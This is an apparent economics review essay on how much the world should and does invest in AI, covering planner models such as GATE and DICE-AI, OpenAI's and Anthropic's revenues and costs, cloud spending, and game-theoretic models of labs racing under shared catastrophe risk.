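In the default run that Potlogea and Ho describe, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, or about 24 percent of world output. That is about 65 times the $381 billion of capital expenditure that Wachter and Wachter count for that year. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model three months earlier, gives a slightly lower figure of 20 percent of output, or nearly $20 trillion a year.

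Potlogea and Ho attribute the result to how much full automation would be worth. Workers around the world earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and much of that income would go to AI if it could do all their tasks. By the crudest estimate, an investor who could collect all of that income would gain $25 trillion by bringing full automation forward six months. The planner therefore spends heavily on AI years before it produces much, and moves money out of ordinary capital to do so.

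The $50 trillion figure better reflects what a private investor could earn than what the planner gains. If AI takes over a job and nothing else changes, the wage goes to the owner of the chips and the world is no richer. The planner, who cares about total consumption, benefits only when the economy produces more. In GATE, output grows because people can build digital workers much faster than the human population grows, and because displaced workers can move to the tasks that remain.

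An important assumption in Epoch AI's model is that the planner knows from the start exactly how much automation each amount of compute will bring. Davidson's investors instead wait until AI has shown its potential. Actual spending since 2024 falls between the two. Companies have invested well before any visible gain in productivity, as the planner does, but far less than the planner would.

### The effect of uncaptured benefits and uncertainty

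Epoch AI built optional features into GATE that make the planner more cautious. One of them, the "R&D wedge", represents research benefits that the company paying for the research cannot keep. If competitors copy a laboratory's better training method, the laboratory gains only part of the value and has less reason to pay for such work. When Potlogea and Ho set the wedge at 10, so that the planner counted each dollar of research as if it were 10 cents, the model's investment in 2025 barely changed.

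This result is surprising because economists usually expect too little research when those who fund it don't capture all its benefits. Part of the explanation may be that the wedge reduces only the perceived return on research. The planner still counts the full value of the work that chips do, whereas a real company may have to share that value with its customers. If competing AI companies cut their prices until they barely cover their costs, most of the benefit goes to the buyers, and the prospect of full automation attracts much less investment. GATE has no companies or prices, so it cannot include this effect.

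The second feature is uncertainty about how far automation can go. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50 percent chance that AI would never do more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it could eventually do all of them. When the model included both this uncertainty and the R&D wedge, initial investment fell from 24 percent of world output to around 15 percent, or about $16 trillion a year.

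Even this planner faces less uncertainty than a real investor. The model only allows scenarios that are identical up to the point where automation stops, so the planner is certain that AI will reach 30 percent of tasks and knows how much compute that will take. By the calculation above, AI that can do 30 percent of tasks can more than double the supply of effective labor, so even the bad outcome is very valuable. An investor in 2025 also had to consider that AI might stall at 5 percent, or that the next 5 percent might take a hundred times as much compute as expected.

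A third feature stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three features, world output still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho compare the 12 percent with the fastest growth of East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

### Too little investment or too few obstacles

The default run also has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027. At that rate, world output would double in less than three and a half years, compared with a little over 23 years at the recent rate of about 3 percent a year. Potlogea and Ho call growth that fast in 2027 extremely unlikely. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI says GATE's results are conditional on their assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

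The gap between the model's predicted investment and actual investment could mean that the world invests far too little in AI, or that the model leaves out real obstacles. Potlogea and Ho regard their result as some evidence that investment is too low, but say this must be weighed against the harm AI development could do. They say they cannot identify the main cause of the gap. Their candidates include fear of future regulation or special taxes on AI profits, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and investors' tendency to expect life to go on as normal.

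The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin review the model in a podcast, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Fradkin finds underinvestment plausible. Earlier work on general-purpose technologies, which are useful across much of the economy, suggests that society spends too little on them because inventors capture so little of the gain. But companies racing for a dominant position may spend too much. Fradkin guesses that the push toward underinvestment is stronger. Benzell is more concerned about waste, because several laboratories are training similar models. With five leading laboratories, he would divide the training compute in the economic model by five, though he notes that this might delay progress by only a year if compute grows fast enough.

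Before reading the paper, both reviewers put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and they barely changed their estimates afterward. Slow growth in 2027 would not by itself refute GATE, since the forecast assumes that the world has been investing trillions of dollars a year since 2025, and it has not. Benzell's argument is more damaging because it holds regardless of how much had been invested. Even if AGI arrived immediately and a quarter of all work could be automated without new equipment, companies would have to automate nearly all of that quarter within two years to come near 20 percent growth. Software cannot replace miners and cleaners, and nobody could build enough robots in time.

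GATE leaves these robots out. Its digital workers can perfectly substitute for people in every task, including physical ones, with only compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that they would probably need robots, and that this makes some of the results unrealistic. The model also unrealistically lets a planner who pays enough get chips immediately, although adjustment costs make fast expansion expensive. A real chip factory takes about two years to build, so in 2025 much of a $25 trillion budget could not have been spent.

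Some of the omissions probably lower investment in the model rather than raise it. GATE holds all technology outside AI fixed, so AI never invents a better medicine or a more efficient engine. Some AI researchers also think the model understates how fast AI could improve its own software. If Epoch AI added either effect, AI would be worth more and the planner would probably invest even more, which would widen the gap with actual spending.

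Another weak point is how GATE models the return of output to investment. It has a single representative household whose preferences determine how much the world saves. Benzell objects that automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital, so the effect on saving depends on how these two groups behave. The loop becomes stronger if the owners save most of their new income, and weaker if they spend it or if people save less because they expect to be rich later. He would let users of the model set the saving rate themselves, partly because governments can change it substantially by running deficits.

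Users also can't easily test whether the loop might fail. With the most pessimistic settings the online version allows, Benzell still got growth of 10 percent in 2030. Epoch AI confirms that the model assumes every task eventually becomes automatable with enough compute and innovation. GATE can therefore help researchers study how investment would behave if full automation were coming, but it provides little evidence that it is.

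Obstacles missing from the model probably explain most of the gap. The planner invests $25 trillion because the model turns compute into output so quickly, and that speed also produces the growth forecast that Epoch AI's own researchers reject. If the benefits take longer to arrive or require expensive robots, the best amount to invest today is much smaller. It could still be more than companies spend, since they ignore benefits that go to others.

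### An investment share that first falls and then rises

A newer planner model, DICE-AI, gives a different path for investment, in which the best share of output to invest in AI first falls and later rises. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) presents the model, which adds an AI sector to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate.

Two effects with different timing produce this path. AI speeds up the growth of productivity in the rest of the economy, but new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. The model expresses this as

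productivity growth = ordinary growth + θ × (extra AI output) × A^(−β)

where A is the level of productivity, and θ and β are positive constants. As A rises, the last factor shrinks, so the same amount of AI output adds less and less to growth. If this were AI's only benefit, the planner would invest most heavily at the start and then gradually reduce the share.

AI also automates tasks, which raises the share of income that goes to capital. This effect builds slowly and is largest in the middle and later part of the century. On its own, it would generally make the investment share rise over time. With both effects present, the investment share falls as the first effect fades, then rises again as automation spreads.

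Ye and colleagues run the model for two kinds of AI. The first resembles earlier information technology and leaves growth in output per person at about 2.1 percent a year. The second resembles an industrial revolution and raises growth to 4.1 percent by 2100. With little action on climate change, the best share of output to invest in the first kind is 1.96 percent in 2050 and 3.25 percent in 2100. For the second kind, it is 5.1 percent in 2100. Limiting warming to 2°C raises the 2100 shares to 3.7 and 12.7 percent, because AI investment earns a higher return when there is less climate damage.

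AI spending can rise even as its share of the economy falls, because the economy is growing. The study reports the planner's spending on cutting emissions and the ratio of that spending to AI investment. Dividing the spending by the ratio gives AI investment under the best climate policy. For the modest kind of AI, this is about $4 trillion in 2025, $6 trillion in 2050 and $33 trillion in 2100. The 2025 figure is very rough because the published ratio is rounded to a single digit.

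The same division for the industrial-revolution kind of AI gives about $20 trillion in 2025, or between $14 trillion and $30 trillion allowing for rounding. This is close to GATE's result, although DICE-AI has much slower growth and describes AI in far less detail. Both models use a planner who counts every benefit to society, and DICE-AI has no adjustment costs. Within DICE-AI, moving from the modest kind of AI to the transformative kind multiplies the best investment for 2025 by roughly five. Planner models calculate the best investment from an assumption about AI's eventual value, which has to come from outside the model.

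## What AI earns and how this affects spending plans

Companies can compare the revenue they hope to earn from AI with what customers already pay. The revenue of the leading AI developers grew several-fold in 2026, but most of their business customers report only small gains from using AI. Current revenue is also well below what a year's worth of new data centers would have to earn to justify their cost.

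Suppose an engineering firm uses AI to save $1,000 of staff time and pays the AI developer $100. The developer spends $60 of this renting chips from a cloud provider, which keeps $10 after paying for the chips, building and electricity. The value to the user is $1,000, the developer's revenue is $100, the cloud provider's revenue is $60 and its profit is $10.

Any of these amounts can rise without the next one rising. The engineering firm might save twice as much while competition holds the price at $100. The developer might sell more but use better software to serve the extra customers with the same chips. The cloud provider might rent out more chips but earn no more profit because it paid too much for them. Cloud revenue can also rise even when users gain nothing, because developers use their investors' money to rent chips for research.

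The gap between use and payment is especially large for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people pay for it, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users. More than a billion people therefore use it without paying. OpenAI now shows advertisements in ChatGPT, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts the income from these at $3 billion a year. That is less than $3 a year for each person who doesn't pay.

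### The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and its main rival Anthropic usually announce a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. When a company grows quickly, its run rate is much higher than the revenue it has booked. InterCapital (2026), an investment firm, puts Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 at $9 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

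Anthropic announced a run rate of $14 billion when it raised money in February 2026, as the newsletter Augment Pulse notes, and $47 billion in May. Sherwood News reported figures for 2024 and 2025 from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $50 billion for September 2026, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

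| Company | Date | Run rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2024 | $87 million | Company and press figures |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | $1 billion | Company and press figures |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | $9 billion | Company and press figures |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $14 billion | Company |
| Anthropic | Early in the second quarter of 2026 | $30 billion | Company and press figures |
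| Anthropic | Late May 2026 | $47 billion | Company |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Company |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | About $50 billion | Company, to investors |
| OpenAI | Late September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

The run rate of nearly $70 billion that Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's quarterly revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed person who told Bloomberg that OpenAI took in $10 billion from July to September. A run rate near $70 billion would mean almost $6 billion in a single month, more than half of the quarter's total. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said OpenAI was at $50 billion and expected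 to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Mills's sources may have been describing that forecast.

Anthropic's figures became more reliable in October, when it published the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Its revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. At the third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI on the same basis.

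Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud partners differently. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Anthropic's models and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. For some of its own products, OpenAI would record only the $80. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through such partners, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Even if the partners kept half of that money, an unrealistically large share, Anthropic would still have had about $12.7 billion left in the third quarter, more than OpenAI.

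Both companies' revenue growth has slowed recently. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames stronger competing models and perhaps a seasonal dip, and thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter, but its run rate was then flat through October and November, finishing nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook. The Wall Street Journal's sources for these figures blamed the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

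### The profits of the two developers

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, mostly because of notes it had issued that investors can convert into shares. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that the notes gained value as the company's valuation rose, and that accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as a loss of $72.4 billion. Its operating loss, from running the business itself, was only $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

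Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55 percent of its revenue in that half-year, down from 201 percent a year earlier. In the third quarter, the share rose to just under 60 percent and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. A main cause was $5 billion of compute that Anthropic had rented on short contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

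OpenAI is much further from making a profit. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. Its revenue rose by a little over $3 billion from the second quarter, while its costs rose by about $4 billion. Some of its spending goes to research on future models, so OpenAI does not necessarily lose money on each answer it sells. But if it stopped that research, customers could move to a competitor with better models.

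### Where the growth in cloud sales comes from

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had sales of $33.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 48 percent more than a year earlier. Over the same period, Google Cloud's quarterly sales grew by about 103 percent, from about $15 billion, and Amazon Web Services' grew by 39 percent, from about $33 billion. Together, the three businesses added roughly $39 billion to their quarterly sales in a year.

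This growth has so far been profitable, at least at Google Cloud, where operating income more than tripled, according to The Business Times. But profits look better than usual during a building boom, because companies spread the cost of chips over several years and start counting it only when the chips are in use. Data centers still under construction therefore barely reduce this year's profit.

Some of the growth comes from AI developers. Anthropic spent about $7.8 billion more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter than a year earlier, judging from the nine-month figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and the half-year figures in the Indian Express. If all of that went to these three cloud providers, it would account for a fifth of their growth. OpenAI does not publish its compute costs, but it spent about $21 billion in total that quarter and also rents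 computing capacity from Microsoft. Together, the two developers could therefore account for well over a fifth of the growth, although part of their money goes to Oracle and other suppliers.

Cloud providers' revenue from Anthropic is now safer than their revenue from OpenAI, because Anthropic's customers pay for nearly all of its costs, while investors cover about half of OpenAI's. Both developers still rely on outside money to expand, and some of it comes from their own suppliers. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, it raised another $26 billion from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). If a cloud provider invests $1 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on renting the provider's chips, the provider's sales rise by $1 billion without any user paying more for AI.

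### What business customers gain

McKinsey, a consulting firm, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as the year before. During that year, the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, rose from 27 to 40 percent. Wider use had therefore not led more companies to report an effect on profit. But the 37 percent figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a company whose benefit grew from $1 million to $100 million counts the same in both years.

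The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The share that do rose steadily from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, but far more slowly than AI developers' revenue. A shop that uses a chatbot for its newsletter counts as much as a bank that spends millions on AI, so the share doesn't measure how much businesses spend.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked nearly 750 financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026 how much AI had changed their companies' productivity, revenue and employment. On average, the executives thought AI had raised labor productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025. The economists calculated a gain of only 0.6 percent from the changes in revenue and employment that the same executives attributed to AI, according to their *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence,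 Productivity, and the Workforce"* (2026). For 2026, the executives expected a gain of 3 percent, while their revenue and employment forecasts implied 1.8 percent.

Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is delay, since better work may take time to bring in more sales. The executives could also be overrating AI, which is hard to check because the survey has no comparison with similar firms that did not adopt it. Companies may also be passing their savings on to customers. If an accounting firm uses AI to do a tax return in half the time and halves its price, its workers produce twice as much but bring in no more revenue.

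Most of these companies spend very little on AI. The median firm in the survey had revenue of $46 million and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. Among firms with at least 500 employees, the median was $300,000, though 14 percent planned to spend more than $5 million. Of the firms that had not invested in AI, 42 percent thought the technology was too immature.

Developers' revenue can still grow quickly because a few customers spend very large sums. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. Existing customers also increased their spending to about nine times what the same group had spent a year earlier. Heavy users probably wouldn't do this if they saw no benefit, so their spending is better evidence of value than the Census figures. But large customers can leave, and Anthropic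 estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

### How competition passes gains to users

Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer and costs an AI developer $1 to run. A single seller could charge close to $10 and keep most of the gain. If two developers sell equally good systems, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to $1. The customer then keeps about $9, and the developers have almost nothing left to pay for research.

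A developer with a better system can charge more than a competitor, but only by as much as the extra value its system gives the customer. Suppose the better system's work on a task is worth $10 to a customer, while the competitor's is worth $8 and sells for $1. The customer gains $7 by using the competitor's system, so the leader can charge no more than $3 without leaving the customer worse off. Once the competitor catches up, the leader's price falls to $1.

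OpenAI has already cut some of its prices. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs half as much as two of its other models. It has told investors that lower prices increased use and that more cuts are possible. Its revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter when it was cutting prices, so customers must have bought a lot more. But it also released a popular new model in September, so the effect of the cuts is hard to isolate.

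Competition can therefore raise spending on AI while lowering the return on it. Each developer has to keep training better models to avoid selling at cost, and so do its rivals. Customers get better systems for less money, but investors might earn little. Developers may escape this if customers find it hard to switch, for example because they have built their software around one company's models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's slowdowns after disappointing models suggest that many customers still switch, or at least spend less, when a model falls behind.

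The chip shortage puts the cloud providers in a stronger position, because developers have to outbid each other for chips. If the new data centers end the shortage, the cloud providers will have to compete on price too.

### How much revenue $700 billion of equipment needs

The big technology companies plan to spend a little over $700 billion in 2026. Suppose all of it buys data centers and chips for AI, and the equipment starts work at once. Each year, the equipment must then earn enough to cover its user cost and its operating costs. At Wachter and Wachter's rates, the user cost is 25 percent of the purchase price for depreciation plus 15 percent for the required return. Operating costs, which include electricity, maintenance, staff and sales, are assumed to be another 10 percent.

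Revenue needed in the first full year, in billions of dollars:

| Assumptions | Depreciation | Required return | Operating costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 175 | 105 | 70 | 350 |
| Depreciation of 15 percent | 105 | 105 | 70 | 280 |
| Required return of 10 percent | 175 | 70 | 70 | 315 |
| Required return of 25 percent | 175 | 175 | 70 | 420 |

The owners of the new equipment would therefore need about $350 billion a year from it. Quarterly sales at the three large cloud businesses were $39 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $157 billion at an annual rate. That increase is less than half of what the owners need, and much of it came from equipment bought earlier.

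AI developers would need to earn more than $350 billion, because they have to pay for researchers and sales staff as well as chips. Anthropic spends just under 60 percent of its revenue on compute. If developers with similar costs rented all the new equipment, they would need nearly $600 billion a year from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate, and they need that money to pay for the chips they already use.

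The comparison overstates the gap between spending and sales. Part of the $700 billion pays for warehouses or replaces old servers that already have customers. Google and Meta use many of their chips to improve search and advertising, and that income does not appear in the sales of AI developers or cloud providers. Other companies also sell AI. These corrections would narrow the gap, but they would have to be very large to close it at today's sales.

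### Why growth matters more than current revenue

Companies order equipment well before it starts work and then use it for several years, so they care more about future sales than current ones. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would have to grow 5.6-fold to rise from $108 billion to $600 billion. That would take about two and a half years if revenue doubled every year, a little over four years if it grew 50 percent a year, and more than nine if it grew 20 percent a year. Chips that last four years could pay for themselves if revenue doubled every year, but at 20 percent growth they would be obsolete long before sales reached $600 billion.

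Recent growth fits almost any of these paths. At its third-quarter growth rate, Anthropic would more than quadruple its revenue in a year, while OpenAI's run rate did not grow in the following two months. A single disappointing model can therefore change a forecast greatly, even if it has little effect on the current quarter's revenue.

Revenue must also keep growing because companies plan to buy more equipment each year. Even if spending stayed at $700 billion a year, sales would have to rise for several years because the stock of equipment would still be growing. If a quarter of the equipment wore out each year, the stock would eventually reach $2.8 trillion and, on the assumptions in the main example, would need to bring in $1.4 trillion a year.

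Developers take on much of this risk when they sign long contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with payments extending to 2045. OpenAI has committed to spend about $750 billion by the end of the decade. If it spreads this evenly over four years, it will pay almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current run rate. But most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and can cut back quickly.

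Strong demand gives developers a reason to sign such contracts early. Anthropic had to rent expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, and a company that expects to run short again will want to book more in advance. Weak demand takes longer to affect spending because existing contracts remain in force. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* points out that OpenAI's missed target does not by itself mean weaker chip orders. The miss is more likely to affect the next round of contracts, when OpenAI has to persuade suppliers and investors that its sales will grow again.

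## How the prospect of superhuman intelligence affects spending

A company may build a data center because it expects revenue from AI services that people already buy. It may also build one because it thinks AI could one day far exceed human ability, and that the owner of such a system would earn much more than any AI company does now. This second motive can keep spending high even when sales disappoint. The two motives are hard to separate because the same chips can serve customers this year and train a stronger model next year.

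### A small chance of a very large payoff

Suppose a company thinks a project has a 1 percent chance of producing a system worth $20 trillion to it and will otherwise produce nothing. The expected value is $200 billion, so a company that cares only about the average outcome would pay up to that amount. If the chance is really 0.1 percent, the expected value is only $20 billion. Nobody can determine from past data which probability is right, so two sensible managers could disagree tenfold about how much to spend.

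Wachter and Wachter's investment rule gives a similar result for chips. By that rule, a 1 percent chance of a tenfold jump in the next year raises the capital that firms want by about 6 percent. The same chance of a 100-fold jump raises it by 32 percent, and of a 1,000-fold jump by 181 percent. These figures apply the paper's equation to larger jumps than the paper considers. The chance of either of the two larger jumps can stay at 1 percent only briefly, or the model gives the AI sector infinite value.

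The company must also be able to keep the payoff. If three rivals build equally good systems in the same year, competition could pass most of the $20 trillion to customers.

### AI shares as insurance against lost wages

People may also buy shares in AI companies to protect themselves against losing income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that could lose much of its income if AI replaced its labor. AI shares would pay the most in that case, so the household is willing to pay extra for them.

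In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the household's share halves, so its consumption falls by a quarter. Founders and early investors get the rest through shares that the public cannot buy. Total dividends also rise by 50 percent, and AI companies' share of them rises from 15 to 32 percent. AI companies' dividends therefore grow to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends grow by 20 percent.

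An extra dollar is worth more to the household when the household is poorer. With the risk aversion Chen assumes, a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after the singularity as before. If the chance of a singularity is 1 percent a year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If the chance is 0.1 percent a year, AI shares cost 10.4 times their annual dividend and other shares cost 9.8 times theirs.

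AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, so its numbers need checking. Solving the model's pricing equation again for the 1 percent case gives the same 26.5 and 13.3. Most of the gap comes from insurance. If the household kept its old share of consumption after a singularity, AI shares would cost only about 4 percent more per dollar of dividends than other shares.

The model explains share prices but not investment, though higher share prices make investment easier to finance. A company whose share price doubles can raise $20 billion by selling half as many new shares, so building data centers dilutes its owners less. There is little evidence that people buy AI shares as insurance. Chen points out that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen roughly 50 percent more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but investors could have caused this just by expecting higher profits from technology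 companies.

### Why two racing companies spend more than they would together

Arriving first may be worth a great deal if the winner takes most of the market. Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) published early economic models of such research races. A simpler example shows the main mechanism. Two companies compete for a prize worth $490 billion, and each one's chance of winning, with spending in billions of dollars, is

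own spending / (own spending + rival's spending + 40)

The 40 leaves some chance that neither company succeeds.

If the two companies decided together, each would spend $50 billion. If one of them then spent another $1 billion, its expected winnings would rise by about $2.25 billion. About $1 billion of this would come from a higher chance that somebody wins the prize, and the other $1.25 billion from the rival's lower chance of winning. Together, the companies would only break even on the extra spending, but the one that spent the money would gain about $1.25 billion, so it has a reason to keep adding money until it reaches $120 billion.

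A company's expected profit, in billions of dollars:

| | Rival spends 50 | Rival spends 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends 50 | 125 | 67 |
| Company spends 120 | 160 | 90 |

Spending $120 billion is better in both columns, so both companies do it. Together they spend $240 billion instead of $100 billion, and each expects to earn $90 billion instead of $125 billion. The extra spending raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 71 to 86 percent. If the public would benefit greatly from success, the race could be good for the public even though it is bad for both companies.

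How much a company gains from building superhuman AI first depends on how long it stays ahead. Customers of AI companies have so far seemed willing to switch when a rival releases a better model, which makes a short lead worth little. A lead in superintelligence could be worth much more if the winning system improved itself so fast that nobody could catch up. Companies that expect this have a stronger reason to race than current sales alone would give them.

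### A race between three AI laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a danger that all the racers share. In it, three laboratories develop AI during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

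Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on capability research, which makes its models stronger. It spends another 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A laboratory that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time to reduce the danger, so each laboratory must weigh safety against its chance of winning.

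Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts it:

required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ measures how much a month's lead matters (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). The first term is 0.75 percent, three times the discount rate, because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The second term, 7.5 percent, reflects the odds of winning the prize that a faster laboratory takes from its rivals. A racing laboratory would therefore accept the delay only if it reduced the danger by about 8.3 percent, measured in cumulative hazard. If the three laboratories decided together, a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough.

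| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
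| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Removing the reward for speed closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and a common rule, or about 91 percent of the gap. If each laboratory already takes into account all the danger it creates, removing the reward closes only 39 percent of the gap. Gan averages the two results and attributes about 65 percent of the gap to the contest between laboratories. The average drops to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

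A laboratory can achieve little by slowing down alone. If it cuts the share of its compute used for research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of the one a common rule would bring.

The racing speed in the first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the laboratories would put half their compute into research. The model can therefore show how strong the contest must be to explain such a race, but it gives no evidence that real companies are in one. No value of κ produces the 50 percent share if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent.

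The model is also of little use for understanding total spending, because in it the laboratories' compute doubles every six months whatever they do. Under the common rule, their compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, and the model leaves out who pays for the chips. If investors had to wait nearly six years for the payoff, they might stop funding that growth.

### When companies stop racing

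Companies may slow down on their own if they think a disaster is likely enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady speed below that maximum. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and safety research moves at half that speed. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by 10 percent a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, it grows by 5 percent, with no risk of disaster. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, which is worthwhile for the firms if the risk of disaster is below 5 percent a year.

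A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses more. Its own progress now adds 10 percent a year instead of 20, while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It will slow down alone only if the risk of disaster is above 10 percent a year. In general, if α is the gain from a firm's own progress, β the loss from its rival's, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum, the two limits are

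(1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α

Below the first limit, two firms that start level with safety research will not limit themselves to its pace forever. Between the two limits, both racing and restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Above the second limit, a firm no longer has good reason to race at all times just because its rival does. But a leader far ahead of safety research may still keep going, because it would lose too much by waiting for that research to catch up.

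Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain because a firm can build up a lead with unreleased models before its rival notices. In the example, if firms discount future profits at 12 percent a year and the risk is 6 percent, restraint lasts only if progress becomes visible within about three years. If the risk is 8 percent, the limit is about 11 years. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in outside evaluators who work inside AI companies and report on unreleased models.

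*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model, in which a firm that stops can never restart. Two firms stop at a definite point if each sees immediately when the other stops and the risk eventually outweighs the gain from further progress. If they learn too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever. If each thinks its rival is likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster strikes.

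Neither model includes development costs, so both are more useful for judging how fast companies want to move than how much they will spend. They also include only the firms' own losses, so a company that cared about harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower level of risk than the models predict.

### What executives and governments say

Some leaders of AI companies say they would slow down if their competitors did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

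A month later, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would now stop for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This change to a written policy is better evidence of a race than general remarks about competition.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Wachter and Wachter cite a forecast by Amodei that the industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure, though nobody has promised that money.

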